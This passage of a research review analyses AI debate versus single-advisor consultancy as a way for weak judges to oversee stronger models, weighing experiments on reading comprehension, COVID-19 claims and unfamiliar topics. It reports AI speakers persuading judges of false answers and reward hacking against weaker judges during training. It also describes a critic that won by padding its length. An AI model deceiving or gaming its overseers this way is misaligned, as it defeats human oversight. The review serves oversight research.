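The same reasoning lets a weak judge settle questions that are too big to check directly. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, two more than there really are. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those counts has to be wrong, and the opponent says which. They repeat this process on the half with the wrong count, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that number.

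Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. If a single AI presents an answer with its evidence, the same judge can decide only questions in NP, an almost certainly smaller class in which every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check.

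Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of computing steps to play perfectly. They designed new protocols that need far fewer steps.

In the proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither is forced to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether the honest debater wins. To test debate before AI systems could outthink people, Irving and colleagues also suggested giving the debaters information that the judge can't see.

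"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. With six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel, so this is weak evidence about arguments in words.

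The assumption is about lies that someone tries to refute, so the truth may have little advantage without an opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones when the people they talked to were unsure of the answer.

### Why the advisor is wrong half the time

Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, which simulates a worst case and keeps the scores comparable. If the consultant were right 84% of the time, a judge could reach 84% accuracy by always agreeing, without weighing the arguments. With an even split, that judge would score 50%, the same as someone guessing after a debate. Any accuracy above 50% must come from the arguments and evidence, or from what the judge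 already knew.

The drawback is that a win over such an unreliable advisor may not carry over to one who is usually right.

### Early tests with a story the judge had not read

The first tests compared debate with no advice. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for the right or wrong answer to questions about long stories, most of them science fiction. Judges could read the story, but only for 90 seconds. Quotations from the story made judges more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

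In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counterarguments, which the earlier experiment lacked, and gave judges up to five minutes with the story. When judges had little incentive to abstain, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counterarguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

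Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but gave the judge no direct access to the story. Debaters and consultants could read it and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the speakers came from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced the human speakers in a second set of sessions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judge and used only AI speakers. For their main results, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model picked the most persuasive. The table gives judge accuracy in both experiments.

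| Experiment | Speakers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human | Human | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | Human | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | Human | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 76% | 54% |

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment got 60% right with no help, and AI judges got 48%. Consultancy therefore helped too, though only slightly for the AI judges.

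The second row is unusual in that debate had no advantage, likely because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

If so, a gap in judges' accuracy between the two setups should appear when the AIs are better at lying, and Khan and colleagues found one. Making lone consultants more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the debater with the wrong one.

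Michael and colleagues examined judges' wrong decisions. In 52% of those after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of those after human debates, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence. Greater skill should help dishonest consultants withhold evidence and help honest debaters use it.

The 10-point difference with human speakers is less certain than it looks. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, with a p-value of .04, and the team started running consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different set of speakers. But Khan and colleagues found a difference of the same size for human judges, which is good support for the result.

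Both experiments depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would be unable to tell. Debate may have helped mainly by revealing hidden passages, which would be less useful to a judge who can already see all the evidence but can't follow it.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a single advisor on nine sets of questions, with AI models as speakers and judges. Three sets came with an article that only the speakers could read. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judges could see everything the speakers could.

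Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also generally beat the judge answering alone, although giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate was at most slightly better than the judge answering alone, and the weakest judge did better without it. Kenton and colleagues concluded that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant was assigned the right and wrong answers equally often.

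They therefore also tested "open consultancy", in which the consultant defends the answer it believes. The consultant was now right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the other text questions. Judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In "open debate", where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

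Overall, judges were no more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy, and they were less accurate on the questions with a hidden article. If the advisor is right 84% of the time, each percentage point of accuracy lost on its right answers cancels out about five points (84/16) gained on its wrong ones. An opponent therefore improves average accuracy only if it is very good at exposing errors and does almost no harm when the advisor is right.

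Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for training, though. A developer who rewards an AI for a wrong answer teaches it to repeat the error, while failing to reward a right answer only slows learning. So a procedure that catches more wrong answers could be worth using even if it leaves average accuracy unchanged.

### Hearing both sides or hearing an exchange

A debate gives the judge a case for each answer and lets the speakers attack each other's case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two features with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments from two consultants who defend opposite answers without responding to each other.

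| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for almost all of the improvement on easy questions. On hard questions, it accounted for 5.3 of the 9.0 points, and the exchange may account for the rest. Judges in the same study were as accurate after one turn of the exchange as after two, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

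### When the critic knows better than the judge

Newer experiments let speakers choose what to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy. In both, the same AI model solved a programming problem or visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. Only debate included a critic, which agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided.

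They tested five pairs of models. With three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, while the other two pairs showed no effect. The score weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the benefit came from spotting wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. The judges in these pairs also checked the critic's claims, for example by working through a case in which the program was supposed to fail. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise what it had said without checking it. In one of these pairs, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

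Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so a general difference in ability could explain the result. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own solution did not close the gap, so the benefit there probably came from examining the first solution.

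All of these experiments measured the judge's decisions at a single point in time. Debate is meant mainly as a training method, and an AI in training has many chances to learn what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using approval from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, it became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones during training, but with a critic it stayed reliable for much longer.

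The critic also raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The gain is small, but a weak baseline is a less likely explanation for it because the solver in the comparison was a single AI trying to win approval, and nobody had assigned it wrong answers.

This result depended on a word limit, however. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Capping critiques at 150 words solved this. The 2018 assumption is about how hard it is to defend a lie, but debate also works only if true answers survive false objections, and a biased judge can let those objections succeed easily. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise argues that adversarial persuasion requires a capable judge, and proposes that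 the systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points a weak judge can verify.

### Speaking order and belief

Judges may also favour whoever speaks last. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four AI models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, so that the second could answer the first in every round, the judge favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing of models.

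Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that taking turns made no significant difference to judge accuracy. The two results are compatible. If the debater with the right answer speaks second half the time, a bias toward the second speaker raises accuracy in those debates and lowers it in the others, so average accuracy may barely change. The bias would still be a problem for anyone relying on a single debate.

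Carro and colleagues also asked each model for its own view beforehand. Models won more often when they defended what they believed, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant.

A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge already shared the debaters' views. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, regardless of which debater argued for it. Models with similar training may well hold similar opinions, in which case a debater defending its own view would often be defending the judge's too. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not test whether the judge was getting closer to the truth.

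Before the turn-taking debates, the researchers described to the model a judge who was likely to disagree with it, then asked it to choose a side to defend. The models often chose the judge's view over their own. In these debates, the other model then had to take the opposite side, but under the 2018 proposal both debaters could pick the answer the judge wanted to hear, leaving nobody to refute it. If that answer was wrong, a debater who chose a different one could still win by exposing the error, but only if the judge was willing to be persuaded.

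## AI debate when judges already hold a view

In the reading experiments, judges knew nothing about the story, so they had no initial reason to prefer either answer. Someone checking what an AI system says about vaccines or climate change usually has an opinion already, and may be too easy on arguments that agree with it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that an AI judge usually chose the same side of a question whichever debater defended it. The paper recommends measuring judges' beliefs in advance and testing whether debate reduces the influence of those beliefs. Two experiments have measured the beliefs of human judges, one using claims about COVID-19 and the other using scientific topics that few people know much about.

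### COVID-19 claims and two groups of judges

Rahman and colleagues needed expert-checked claims that people still disagreed about. They took 121 from a dataset of COVID-19 claims that experts had compared with journal articles. One is that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, and another is that people without symptoms play only a minor role in spreading the disease. The researchers left out claims that were vague, out of date or easy to judge from the wording alone.

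The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The skeptical judges believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

In each session, a judge read a claim, called it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed, with either one consultant or two debaters, and the judge could ask questions in either case. The judge then answered again. The consultants and debaters were all copies of the AI model GPT-4o. They could cite web pages, including pages of misinformation that supported the false version of a claim, but the judge couldn't open these pages. The consultant's instructions put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". There were 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

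| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Judges were significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy, overall and in the mainstream group. The 4.7-point gap among skeptical judges was not significant (p = .2).

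Debate made mainstream and skeptical judges more accurate by the same 7 points, so the 15.2 points do not measure how much debate improved mainstream judges. The groups differed in how they responded to a single consultant, who made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and skeptical judges 5 points more accurate.

Even that difference between the groups may be due to chance. A significant gap in one group and a nonsignificant gap in the other do not show that the two gaps differ, so Rahman and colleagues tested the difference directly. Compared with consultancy, debate multiplied the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 1.9 for mainstream judges and 1.2 for skeptical ones. In a regression that adjusts for experience with AI tools, the multiplier for mainstream judges was 1.55 times the one for skeptical judges, with a 95% confidence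 interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = .13). Debate may therefore have helped mainstream judges much more than skeptical ones, or slightly less, so the data do not establish that it works best for people with mainstream views.

A judge's group also does little to predict whether they began with the right answer, since both groups got a little over 60% right at the start. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing how cloth compares with surgical material. The study therefore shows how people with different outlooks respond to arguments, but it only partly tests whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief.

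In the published version of the study, Rahman and colleagues also had human judges assess claims about climate change, and they report that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably closer to 4.

### Fewer abandoned right answers

Debate was better than consultancy at keeping mainstream judges from giving up right answers, but not at correcting their mistakes. These judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. They replaced a wrong answer with the right one in about 15.5% of sessions under both procedures.

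Even when judges were fairly sure of a right answer at the start, with a confidence of 70 or more, they abandoned it 26.7% of the time after consultancy and 13.1% after debate. When their initial confidence was 40 or less, they abandoned it 40.7% of the time after consultancy and 11.8% after debate. Debate and consultancy did not differ significantly in how often judges corrected wrong answers, at any level of confidence.

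After debate, judges also had a better idea of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong). A judge who is 90% confident scores .01 when right and .81 when wrong, so lower scores are better. The average score fell from .272 to .231 with debate and rose from .266 to .335 with consultancy.

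Someone who always says 50% scores .25, so judges' confidence after consultancy was a worse guide than no information. The scale may be part of the problem. With only two options, nobody should be less than 50% confident in the answer they chose, but judges could enter any number down to 0, and some probably used low numbers to mean they were guessing. That would raise the scores for both procedures, so it probably doesn't explain why one rose and the other fell.

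The danger of consultancy is clearest among the mainstream judges who stayed wrong. Their confidence rose by an average of 20 points after talking to a consultant, compared with about 10 after a debate.

The debaters may have protected right answers by bringing up more contrary evidence. Two AI models checked the transcripts for persuasion strategies, and both detected the use of conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, compared with 43–56% of consultancies. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare in both formats. However, these ratings do not show which arguments changed anyone's mind.

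### Repeated judges and the order of the procedures

The 448 sessions of each procedure came from far fewer people. The average judge completed 6.6 consultancies, and those who went on to judge debates completed 8.8. One unusually perceptive or gullible judge therefore affects several results, and a test that treats the sessions as independent will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Rahman and colleagues gave each judge a personal baseline in their regressions, including the one that produced the p-value of .13, to account for judges who took part in more than one session. They did not make this adjustment for harmful reversals among mainstream judges. The z of 4.21 they report there is exactly what an ordinary comparison of 20 out of 232 sessions with 52 out of 227 gives, and that comparison treats every session as coming from a different person. The regressions also have no term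 for the claims, although different judges assessed the same ones.

The overall gap of 10 points is probably still significant despite this problem. In a simple test that treats sessions as independent, the gap is about 3.2 times its standard error. If each judge contributes between seven and nine sessions, the gap would stop being significant only if the correlation between results from the same judge reached about .25. Judges' true accuracy would then vary with a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points, which seems too much for true-or-false questions with an average accuracy of around 65%.

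A more serious problem is that the judges completed their consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of the 68 to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. So the debate judges were a more careful group and had already practised on several consultancies with the same AI model, which may explain some of debate's advantage.

The selected judges were only slightly more accurate before hearing any arguments (63.2% against 61.4%), so they did not know much more about COVID-19. But we can't infer much from that comparison about how well they evaluated arguments, the skill the researchers had selected them for. People can differ a lot in this skill. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the better half of the judges were at least 90% accurate on debates between humans, while the average for all judges was 84%.

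Comparing the same 51 people in both procedures would remove the effect of selection but not of practice. Michael and colleagues started with debates, added consultancies later and also found a gap of 10 points. This is somewhat reassuring, because practice with consultancy can't explain their result.

### Ten topics that few people know

Carro and colleagues had each person judge in only one session. They kept answers from 507 people across five versions of the experiment, two of which added a discussion after the debate. They chose 10 less familiar topics, such as exascale computing, lab-grown embryo models and mirror life (molecules built as mirror images of those found in nature).

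Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that nobody has managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. Believing the false general statement makes the false specific one more plausible, so the researchers could predict which judges were likely to start with the wrong answer.

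The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and argued that the ban had closed off an existing market. The other side replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist. Debate judges read a finished transcript of three rounds, while consultancy judges questioned the consultant live, so only consultancy judges could probe weak points. The COVID-19 study did not have this difference.

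The table shows accuracy on the specific question.

| General belief at the start | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% → 70.2% (47 people) | 60.4% → 58.3% (48 people) |
| Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% (45 people) | 37.5% → 34.4% (32 people) |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% (92 people) | 51.25% → 48.75% (80 people) |

Accuracy improved significantly with debate after correction for the number of tests (p = .028), but barely changed with consultancy. Most of the improvement came from people with the wrong general belief, although neither belief group was large enough for its own change to be significant. These people also had more room to improve, and their accuracy was still below chance after the debate.

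This result is partly encouraging for debate. Jarrett and Sherriffs found in 1953 that a debate pushed men further toward the side they already favoured, and that did not happen here. But the judges were not committed to their beliefs. Their confidence in the specific answer averaged only 58 out of 100 before the debate, and few people have much at stake in the history of supersonic aircraft. The COVID-19 study recruited people with firm opinions that did not determine their answers, while Carro and colleagues recruited people whose opinions did influence their answers but were probably easy to change. Neither experiment shows what debate does to a firm belief that leads directly to the wrong answer.

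Final accuracy was also low, at 57.6%, only slightly better than guessing. Human judges reached 84% to 88% in the best reading experiments. The obvious difference is that speakers in the reading experiments could quote passages that software had verified. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no verified quotations and only 100 words per turn, so a judge who had never heard of mirror molecules had to decide which of two confident debaters was telling the truth. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, without having experts check them.

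### Is debate better than consultancy here?

As with the mainstream and skeptical judges, an improvement in one group and none in the other does not prove that the procedures differ. Carro and colleagues say they compared procedures using Fisher's exact test, but for single human judges they report only the comparison between the two versions of debate, not the one between debate and consultancy.

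In a rough comparison based on their figures, 53 of 92 people had the right answer after debate and 39 of 80 did after consultancy, a gap of 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −6 to 24). The consultancy group happened to include a larger share of people with the right general belief. Comparing people with the same general belief raises the gap to about 11 points, which could still easily be due to chance.

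Comparing the changes in accuracy gives a stronger result. Debate judges gained 16.3 points and consultancy judges lost 2.5, a difference of 18.8 points (interval about 2 to 36). But this comparison probably overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started low, at 41.3%. A group that starts low partly through bad luck tends to do better the next time, whatever happens in between.

We can check this with another 232 people in the experiment, who read a debate and answered the question again before discussing it with anyone. When they are combined with the original 92, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect than 16. With all 324 people included, final accuracy is about 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy, the same gap as in the COVID-19 study. The interval is still wide, from about −2 to 22 points,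 because only 80 people took part in consultancy.

The procedures again differ most clearly in how often judges abandoned right answers. The table below converts the published percentages for both experiments into separate rates for judges who started out right and judges who started out wrong.

| Experiment | Procedure | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 15% (43 of 283) | 45% (74 of 165) |
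| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 31% (85 of 275) | 46% (79 of 173) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 11% (4 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |

In both experiments, consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did, but it also led people to abandon two to four times as many right ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people abandoned right answers in 4 of 38 cases with debate and 18 of 41 with consultancy, a difference that would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. This comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating, but the result closely matches the pattern in the COVID-19 study.

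Judges of COVID-19 debates moved toward the right answer 74 times and away from it 43 times, which suggests that they could tell, at least some of the time, which side had the better case. The two sides did not cancel out, unlike the strong opposing frames in Chong and Druckman's experiments. If debate simply made judges cautious, so that they kept their original answer when each side undermined the other, it should also have reduced the number of corrections, but it hardly did.

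The value of debate to someone supervising an AI system therefore depends on how often people are right before they ask for advice. If nearly all of a group's first answers are wrong, these figures give no reason to expect debate to help more than a single advisor who is right half the time. If most of the group's first answers are right, debate does much less damage.

### Confidence after the session

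Consultancy made Carro and colleagues' judges much more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while that of debate judges, whose accuracy had improved, rose from 58 to 68. The consultancy judges seem to have taken talking to a fluent expert as a reason to be surer of whatever they ended up believing.

After a debate, judges' confident answers were more likely to be correct. In a sample that combined single judges with people who later took part in discussions, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. A supervisor could therefore act on the confident answers and send the rest for further checking, but only 28% of answers would meet that threshold, and a quarter of those would still be wrong.

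Judges who were less confident before the debate also gained about 4 points more than confident ones, but the difference was not significant. Rahman and colleagues' figures for corrected answers are similarly inconclusive, so it is unclear whether debate works better on people who know they are unsure.

### Questions the debate did not cover

A debate would be more useful if it improved a judge's understanding of the wider topic instead of settling one question. Carro and colleagues tested whether debates do this by having 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

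These people were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the related question afterwards. Because the questions differed, the researchers compared the second figure with guessing instead of with the first figure. It was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%).

Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is almost identical to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about. The interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, which is consistent with the benefit carrying over completely or not at all. The design also made transfer easier than usual. Debaters had to base every argument on one of the general statements, so a judge who concluded from the debate that supersonic airliners existed already had most of the answer to the next question.

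### Several judges

Some judges who read debates then discussed them in small groups moderated by a researcher. Their accuracy stayed about the same, at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion, like consultancy, seems to have made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

Voting looked more useful. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into sets of three and took the majority view in each set. The majority was right in 43.1% of sets before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more.

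These sets reuse answers from the other conditions, so they are not further evidence that debate works. Most of the improvement over a single judge is also what arithmetic predicts. If each of three judges is right with probability p and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³,

which is 63% when p is .586. The same formula works against a group whose members are right less than half the time, as people with the wrong general belief still were after the debate. A panel of such people will do worse than one of them alone.

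### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so both teams also tested AI models in their place. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the human judges' survey answers, including age, politics, education and views on COVID-19. When judging debates with a persona, the model was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters could see the persona and 77.3% if they couldn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

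The personas did not make the model better at matching the verdicts of the people they described. After debates, it agreed with the corresponding human 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. The higher accuracy may be useful in itself, but it is little evidence of how a 60-year-old skeptic would respond to the same debate. The same model also served as both judge and debaters, so the study did not test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger system.

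Carro and colleagues got mixed results with weaker judges. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The small open model Gemma fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges started with far more knowledge than the humans had, so a debate could improve their answers less and harm them more.

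The researchers then instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it had been given, so its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when that belief was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in the same condition rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to tell whether these results reflect persuasion, because the researchers told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and models may have balanced the two instructions differently.

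Small models also had a bias, unrelated to their beliefs, that depended on the order of the arguments. Llama, another open model, was right after 83% of debates when the argument for the right answer appeared first on the page and after 42% when it appeared second. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates, where the speakers took turns, the bias favoured the second speaker instead.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics to their tests on code and logic, and again found that debate did better than consultancy only with judges above a certain level of capability. Elasky and Nakasako also report that when debaters chose their own answers, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, largely because judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong. This could not happen in the studies by Rahman and colleagues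 and Carro and colleagues, which always assigned one debater the right answer.

### Education and trust

The older persuasion studies divided audiences by education as well as by prior attitude, but neither of these experiments shows whether education matters in AI debate. Rahman and colleagues asked the human judges about their education and used the answers to write the AI personas, but did not report the judges' accuracy by education. Their regressions adjust for experience with AI tools and for either politics or place of residence. Carro and colleagues report no measure of education.

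Neither team asked judges how honest or competent they found the speakers. Judges rated their confidence in their own answers, but they could be confident because they trusted the speaker, because the evidence persuaded them, or because they distrusted the speaker and concluded the opposite. Judges kept more right answers in debates than with a lone consultant, but the experiments can't show whether this was because they trusted the consultant too much or because a second speaker gave them the argument they were missing. Having judges rate their trust in each speaker after every round would help separate these explanations, particularly if they did so before learning which side was right.

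## Predictions from message research checked against the debate results

Predicting these results from message research first requires deciding what a debate corresponds to. A consultant fits that research easily because it is a single speaker defending one position. In a debate, the judge hears two speakers with opposite aims, and neither controls which objections come up, so a debate is neither a one-sided nor a two-sided message.

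In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues told the consultant not to concede to the other side and to answer the judge's questions, but they did not ask it to raise objections itself. They told each debater to use the second round to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument and the third to answer the opponent's criticisms. A debate was therefore almost certain to include objections and replies, whereas in a consultancy they depended on what the judge asked and what the consultant chose to mention. Michael and colleagues say that in consultancy the burden of drawing out the truth falls entirely on the judge.

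Consultancy is not purely one-sided either. About half of Rahman and colleagues' consultants used conflicting evidence, meaning facts that directly contradict a disputed claim. Those defending the right answer used it more often (52–56%) than those defending the wrong one (43–48%).

One session shows what this could look like. The consultant had to argue against a true claim, that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. It brought up a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou that seemed to support the claim, then argued that the direction of the airflow, not the air conditioning itself, had spread the virus. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that could contain the virus. The consultant granted that they can, but said that nobody had linked an infection to virus found in such systems. The judge went from 75% confident that the claim was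 true to 100% confident that it was false.

The consultant had in effect delivered a refutational two-sided message, and it persuaded the judge of the wrong answer. An opposing debater could have asked where the airflow came from. The session would count as a success in a persuasion experiment but as a failure in a study of judge accuracy.

A single speaker can also gain credibility without anyone else losing any, whereas a debate judge has to decide which debater to trust more. If admitting a weakness made both debaters seem equally honest, it wouldn't help the judge choose.

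### Why a persuasive advisor need not make judges more accurate

Suppose a share *a* of judges would be right without any advice. A consultant with the right answer raises this share by *g*, and a consultant with the wrong answer lowers it by *l*. If the consultant is right half the time, average accuracy is

½(*a* + *g*) + ½(*a* − *l*) = *a* + (*g* − *l*)/2.

When *g* and *l* are equal, accuracy stays at *a*, however persuasive the consultant is. Making the consultant more persuasive improves accuracy only if it increases *g* more than it increases *l*.

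Rahman and colleagues report results separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer. Combining those figures gives this table.

| Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after | Judge ended with consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| All | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 73.0% |

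Judges agreed with the consultant's answer in 50% of sessions at the start and 73% at the end, so the consultants were very persuasive. But consultants arguing for the right answer raised accuracy by 22.0 points, and those arguing for a wrong answer lowered it by 23.5, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The consultancies run by Carro and colleagues had a similar result, with 16 people moving to the right answer and 18 moving away from it.

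*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides a more direct test, because the researchers trained a consultant to be more persuasive and measured the effect on the judge's accuracy. After training, an AI judge sided with the consultant in about 50% of sessions, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. When the researchers trained models to win debates instead, accuracy rose by 4 points. They suggest that a simple tactic such as repetition works equally well for true and false answers, so rewarding it can't help the judge.

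Debate can avoid the cancellation if an opponent hurts the wrong side more than the right side. In the COVID-19 experiment, a consultant with the right answer persuaded 83.9% of judges, while a debater with the right answer persuaded 70.1%, a loss of about 14 points. With an opponent, the dishonest speaker's share fell from 62.6% to 29.9%, a loss of about 33 points. Half the difference between those losses is 9.4 points, which is debate's lead in accuracy over a consultant who is right exactly half the time. We couldn't have predicted such unequal losses from an average effect of refutation on persuasion.

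The same figures show how reliable a consultant would have to be to match debate. If the consultant is right with probability *p*, judge accuracy equals debate's 70.1% when

*p* × 83.9% + (1 − *p*) × 37.4% = 70.1%,

which gives a *p* of about .70. A rough 95% interval runs from .58 to .83, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same judges took part in many sessions. Consultants influenced mainstream judges more than skeptical ones, so the break-even point is also higher for mainstream judges, at about 74% compared with 63%.

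This calculation assumes that judges would react to each consultant as they did in the experiment, but they would probably trust an advisor more if they knew it was usually right. This may not matter much at the break-even point, since a judge who accepted everything from an advisor that is right 70% of the time would also be right 70% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the consultant's mistakes are spread randomly across questions. A real advisor is more likely to be wrong on hard questions, where the wrong answer may sound especially plausible. Judges would then catch fewer of its mistakes, and the advisor would need to be right more often to match debate.

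A third assumption has the opposite effect. The debate judges were selected and more practised, so 70.1% may be too high for the judges who took part in the consultancies. If selection and practice account for 3 points of that figure, the break-even point drops to about 64%. Despite this uncertainty, the result fits what Kenton and colleagues found in 2024, when debate lost its overall advantage over consultants who chose their own answers and were right at least 84% of the time.

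### The predictions one by one

Several predictions from message research could apply to AI debate, where the speakers are AI systems and the outcome is a judge's decision. The table gives the status of each prediction in that setting.

| Prediction | Status |
|---|---|
| A consultant who refutes objections persuades more judges than a one-sided one | Untested |
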